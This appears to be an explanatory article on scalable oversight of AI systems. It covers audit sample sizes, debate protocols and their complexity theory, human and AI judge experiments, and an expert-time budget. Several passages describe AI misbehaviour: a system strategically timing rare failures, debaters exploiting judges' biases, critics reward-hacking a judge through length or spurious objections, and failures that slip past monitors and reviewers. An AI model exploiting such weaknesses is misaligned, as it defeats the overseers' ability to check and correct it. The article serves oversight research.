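A system can fail this audit even if its failure rate is below the limit. For example, a system that fails once in 2,000 outputs, half the limit in the second row, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 checks without a failure. The developer can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the audit then needs about 4,700 checks. Allowing two failures takes about 6,300.

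Comparisons don't shorten the audit. Experts who can reliably pick the worse of any two outputs can find the worst of 3,000 with 2,999 comparisons and then label only that one. If it is acceptable, so are the rest, but the total is still 3,000 judgements. A developer who assumes that failures follow a simple pattern, such as a linear boundary, may need far fewer judgements, but an audit is partly meant to catch failures that don't fit the developer's assumptions. Similarly, an AI monitor that flags suspicious outputs may help find failures sooner, but a clean result on those outputs doesn't show how many failures the monitor missed.

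The formula also assumes that experts recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only a share s of failures, the number of checks needed rises to 3/(sε). For a limit of one failure in 1,000, experts who recognise half of failures would need 6,000 checks.

Even a perfect audit limits only how often the system fails, not how much harm the failures do. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that a sufficiently advanced system could strategically control when its rare failures happen. A system that handles a million requests a day could stay within a limit of one failure per 1,000 requests and still fail on the 1,000 requests each day where failure does the most damage.

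### Finding one mistake in a long answer

An expert has to check any single output that matters a great deal. For a long answer, checking a few parts at random works badly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider an organiser who reviews an AI-written conference schedule. If the organiser checks one of J requirements at random, a schedule with a conflict is guaranteed only a 1/J chance of failing the check.

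If a schedule has 100 requirements and conflicts with one of them, the organiser has to check 95 for a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Each extra check gives the organiser another chance to reject a schedule with no conflicts by mistake. If the organiser misreads one satisfied requirement in 100 as a conflict, such a schedule passes all 95 checks 38% of the time.

A second AI system that points to the conflict would reduce the 95 checks to one. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who is right. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the problem and the debate together, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict, provided the debater on the correct side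 argues well.

Any computation with a yes-or-no answer can take the form of a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Suppose a solver claims that a circuit's answer is 0, and a critic claims that it is 1. The debate goes like this:

1. The solver writes down the value of every gate.
2. The critic points to one gate.
3. The judge reads which gate it is, then reads that gate's value and its two inputs.
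4. If the value doesn't follow from the inputs, the critic wins. The critic also wins by pointing to the final gate if the solver has given it the value 1. Otherwise the solver wins.

If the answer is 0, an honest solver writes only correct values, so the critic has no error to point to. If the answer is 1, the solver always loses to a good critic. Correct steps from the true inputs would end in 1, so a solver who writes 0 at the end must have written at least one value that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the critic points to that value.

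Naming one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, and the three values take one bit each, so the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, and doubling the size adds one more. Thirty of these bits identify the gate, and the judge only has to decide whether that one simple step is right. If a single gate were wrong, a judge who picked gates at random would have to check 950 million of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

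### Which problems can such a judge settle?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that O(log n) bits are enough for exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly, where n is the length of the problem. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with n, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The "/poly" allows extra information that depends only on n.

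Irving and colleagues had already shown that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if the judge may do a polynomial amount of work. That work is a computation, so the solver can write it out too, and the critic can point to one wrong step in it. Pointing to a step takes O(log n) bits, because the logarithm of a polynomial in n is at most a constant times log n. Conversely, a judge who reads O(log n) bits can only ever look at polynomially many places, so the debaters can leave out everything else.

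No protocol can do much better, because a judge with k reads can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different places. If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge therefore needs at least log₂ n reads. For a million-bit problem, this minimum is about 20, which is the number Brown-Cohen and colleagues say is needed. But if the judge's original work takes n³ gates, their method needs about 63 reads, still a very small number.

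The theorem makes strong assumptions about everyone involved:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the critic can find any mistake.
- The question has a definite answer, and everyone agrees on what counts as a correct step.
- The judge never gets a step wrong.

A judge who errs at random on 10% of steps gets about 10% of verdicts wrong, however little the judge has to read. Systematic errors are worse because the debaters can look for them. If a judge is systematically wrong about one step in a million, a billion-gate circuit contains about a thousand such steps, and a dishonest critic has to find only one.

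### How well do people judge debates?

People seem to learn something from debates, but they make far more mistakes than the theorem allows. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known science and technology, such as US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the statements before and after reading the debate, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

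In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. In a separate group, where a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is less impressive because the judges started below chance. If debate had only made them abandon their beliefs and guess, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, 53 of whom ended up right, and guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time.

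Combining judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Confidence also helped show which judgements to trust. In a pooled sample, 61.3% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements reached that threshold, so a developer who relied on it would have to send most cases to someone else.

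A debater can also sway people without better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, logical fallacies or extra length. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it worked whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

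Only 30% of the participants could tell which side had used the trick. Those who could were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for the others). The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical trick may work less well, but a system trained to win debates might find tricks that work better.

Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier.

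When overseers know that a system is usually right, spending longer on each check may not catch more mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 participants that a version of GPT-4 was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants read its arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but it gave no overall advantage. In another study, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

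### Can AI judges do some of the work?

AI judges take no expert time, so a developer could leave most checks to them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also played the critic, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

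In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the solver's defence. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

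Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Seven copies of the same model did no better than three, as one would expect if the copies make the same mistakes.

An AI judge must also stay reliable during training, because the system learns whatever makes the judge approve. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the answers got worse, but adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the true answers.

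This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic's answers grew longer and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Researchers could detect this behaviour in both experiments because maths problems have known answers. For tasks without known answers, the developer would need human audits to detect it.

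### Mistakes that nobody can find

A critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

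Suppose a solver claims that a 600-digit number is prime. It supports this with 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factors in a certain range. If exactly one of these is false, the critic can show that the number isn't prime, but it can't tell which smaller claim is wrong. A guess has a one-in-1,000 chance of being right. The solver doesn't know either, so questioning it about each claim would not reveal the mistake.

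The proposed solution, prover–estimator debate, has the critic give a probability for every part instead of picking one. In this example, the critic could assign 99.9% to each of the thousand parts, which amounts to expecting one to be false. The solver then has to argue that some estimate is wrong. If it can't tell the false part from the true ones, it can't find an estimate that is clearly too low, so it gains nothing by hiding the mistake.

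The proof needs conditions that real debates may not meet. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda notes that the critic needs more computing power than the solver, and that the proof finds the critic's strategy with an algorithm that takes exponential time. The solver must also estimate probabilities accurately, and the final answer must be stable, meaning that small errors in those estimates don't change it. An answer supported by several independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but one that depends on every step in a long chain of argument may not be.

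It isn't clear how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice. UK AISI wants researchers to build a dataset that would show whether AI debaters produce them.

### Steps without an agreed answer

Even if a critic can find the weakest step, experts may disagree about whether it is wrong. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI safety research. A team deliberately trains a flawed model and runs an experiment on it. Someone then has to judge how much the result shows about whether a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Splitting the question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge those more reliably, and experts will still disagree about some of them.

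Combining the answers can also go wrong. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, that chance is at least 5%. A judge who checked each paper separately could approve every one and still be far too confident in the conclusion.

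Bowkis and colleagues add that training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. If so, experts will notice a shrinking share of failures as training continues, and each audit will need more checks to support the same conclusion.

### A budget of 1,000 expert hours

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of expert time for a system that writes technical answers. The developer wants to show that the system fails less than once in 1,000 answers, and to check 400 high-stakes answers individually before anyone uses them. The numbers below are assumptions for illustration, including ten minutes for each check, which has some precedent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), participants had up to ten minutes to review each legal case, with or without an AI assistant.

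| Use | Basis for the number | Judgements | Minutes each | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | One for each of 100 kinds of task that the system rarely gets right | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Ratings | Estimate an average score to within about 0.1 points | 600 | 5 | 50 |
| Chosen comparisons | All the remaining time | 1,800 | 5 | 150 |
| Assisted checks | 400 answers, three experts each | 1,200 | 10 | 200 |
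| Random audits | Rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence | 3,000 | 10 | 500 |

Demonstrations go to the tasks with poor coverage, where experts comparing answers would rarely have a good one to pick. The ratings put improvements on different prompts on a common scale, which comparisons can't do. The number of ratings is based on an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points on a ten-point scale. Comparisons get the remaining time because any number of them is useful. If the tenfold saving measured with a simulated judge carried over to people, 1,800 well-chosen comparisons would be as useful as about 18,000 ordinary ones.

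The audit assumes that experts notice every failure and raise no false alarms. Relaxing the second assumption adds little work. If experts wrongly flag 1% of good answers, the audit produces about 30 false alarms, and having three experts recheck each one takes 15 hours.

The next table shows what happens to the budget, in hours, if one assumption changes. Teaching includes demonstrations, ratings and comparisons.

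| Change | Audits | Assisted checks | Left for teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| Failure limit of 1 in 100 | 50 | 200 | 750 |
| Failure limit of 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 200 | None |
| Experts notice half of all failures | 1,000 | 200 | None |
| 99% confidence instead of 95% | 767 | 200 | 33 |
| Twice as many high-stakes answers | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| One expert per assisted check | 500 | 67 | 433 |
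| Demonstrations take two hours | 500 | 200 | 300 |

The failure limit changes the allocation most. If the limit is one failure in 100, three-quarters of the time can go to teaching, but at one in 10,000 the audit alone would take five times the whole budget. Doubling the time per demonstration only moves 100 hours from comparisons to demonstrations.

The developer chooses the failure limit but has to measure the share of failures that experts notice, for example by mixing answers with known faults into the audit. Reviewing a hundred such answers would take about 17 hours, and if the experts found 90 of the faults, the estimate of 90% would have a standard error of three percentage points. Planted faults may be easier to spot than the system's own, especially if training has removed its obvious faults.

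AI assistance is worth using in the audit if it increases the share of failures that experts notice by a larger factor than it increases the time per check. Suppose unassisted experts notice half of all failures and assisted experts notice three-quarters. The audit then needs 4,000 checks instead of 6,000, so assistance saves time as long as an assisted check takes less than 15 minutes.

Whether the 200 hours for assisted checks are worth spending depends on how accurate the experts are. If three independent experts are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If they are each right only 57.6% of the time, like the participants in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment, their majority is right 61% of the time. The developer would then do better to leave those 400 answers unused and spend the hours elsewhere.

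An audit also covers only the version of the system that produced the sample. If the developer trains the system further, the audit has to start again, and two audits would use up the full 1,000 hours. It makes sense to finish teaching first and keep the random audit for a version the developer intends to release.

### What the UK AI Security Institute is asking for

UK AISI wants researchers to answer several questions that this budget leaves open. It asks how to design the process by which people judge individual claims in a debate, and suggests testing different designs. It also asks how to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

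To handle systematic human error, its alignment team suggests assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. A debate protocol could then work out whether errors on that share could reverse the verdict, and report uncertainty if so. This matters for the judge of the billion-gate circuit because a thousand misjudged steps are a tiny share of the total, but any one of them could decide the debate.

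UK AISI's *Learning Theory* agenda asks whether a system can keep its failure rate below ε after release, even if the questions it receives change, and whether developers can limit what it can do in the remaining cases. It also asks for overseers and systems that can abstain from unsafe or uncertain cases while still learning enough from the others. Abstaining could make the failure limit easier to meet, but experts would then have to handle the cases the system declines.

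The same agenda includes a general version of the teaching problem. A system receives a few comparisons or scores, but the true reward depends on facts it can't observe, such as whether someone is suffering. UK AISI asks when this feedback is enough to determine the reward, and how many answers the system needs to learn it to a given accuracy.

If the feedback can't determine the reward, the institute asks for upper and lower limits on it that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. Suppose the answers so far show only that an action is worth between −1,000 and 5. A cautious system would avoid it even if its most likely value were 4, and the experts would need to narrow the range only for actions worth the effort.
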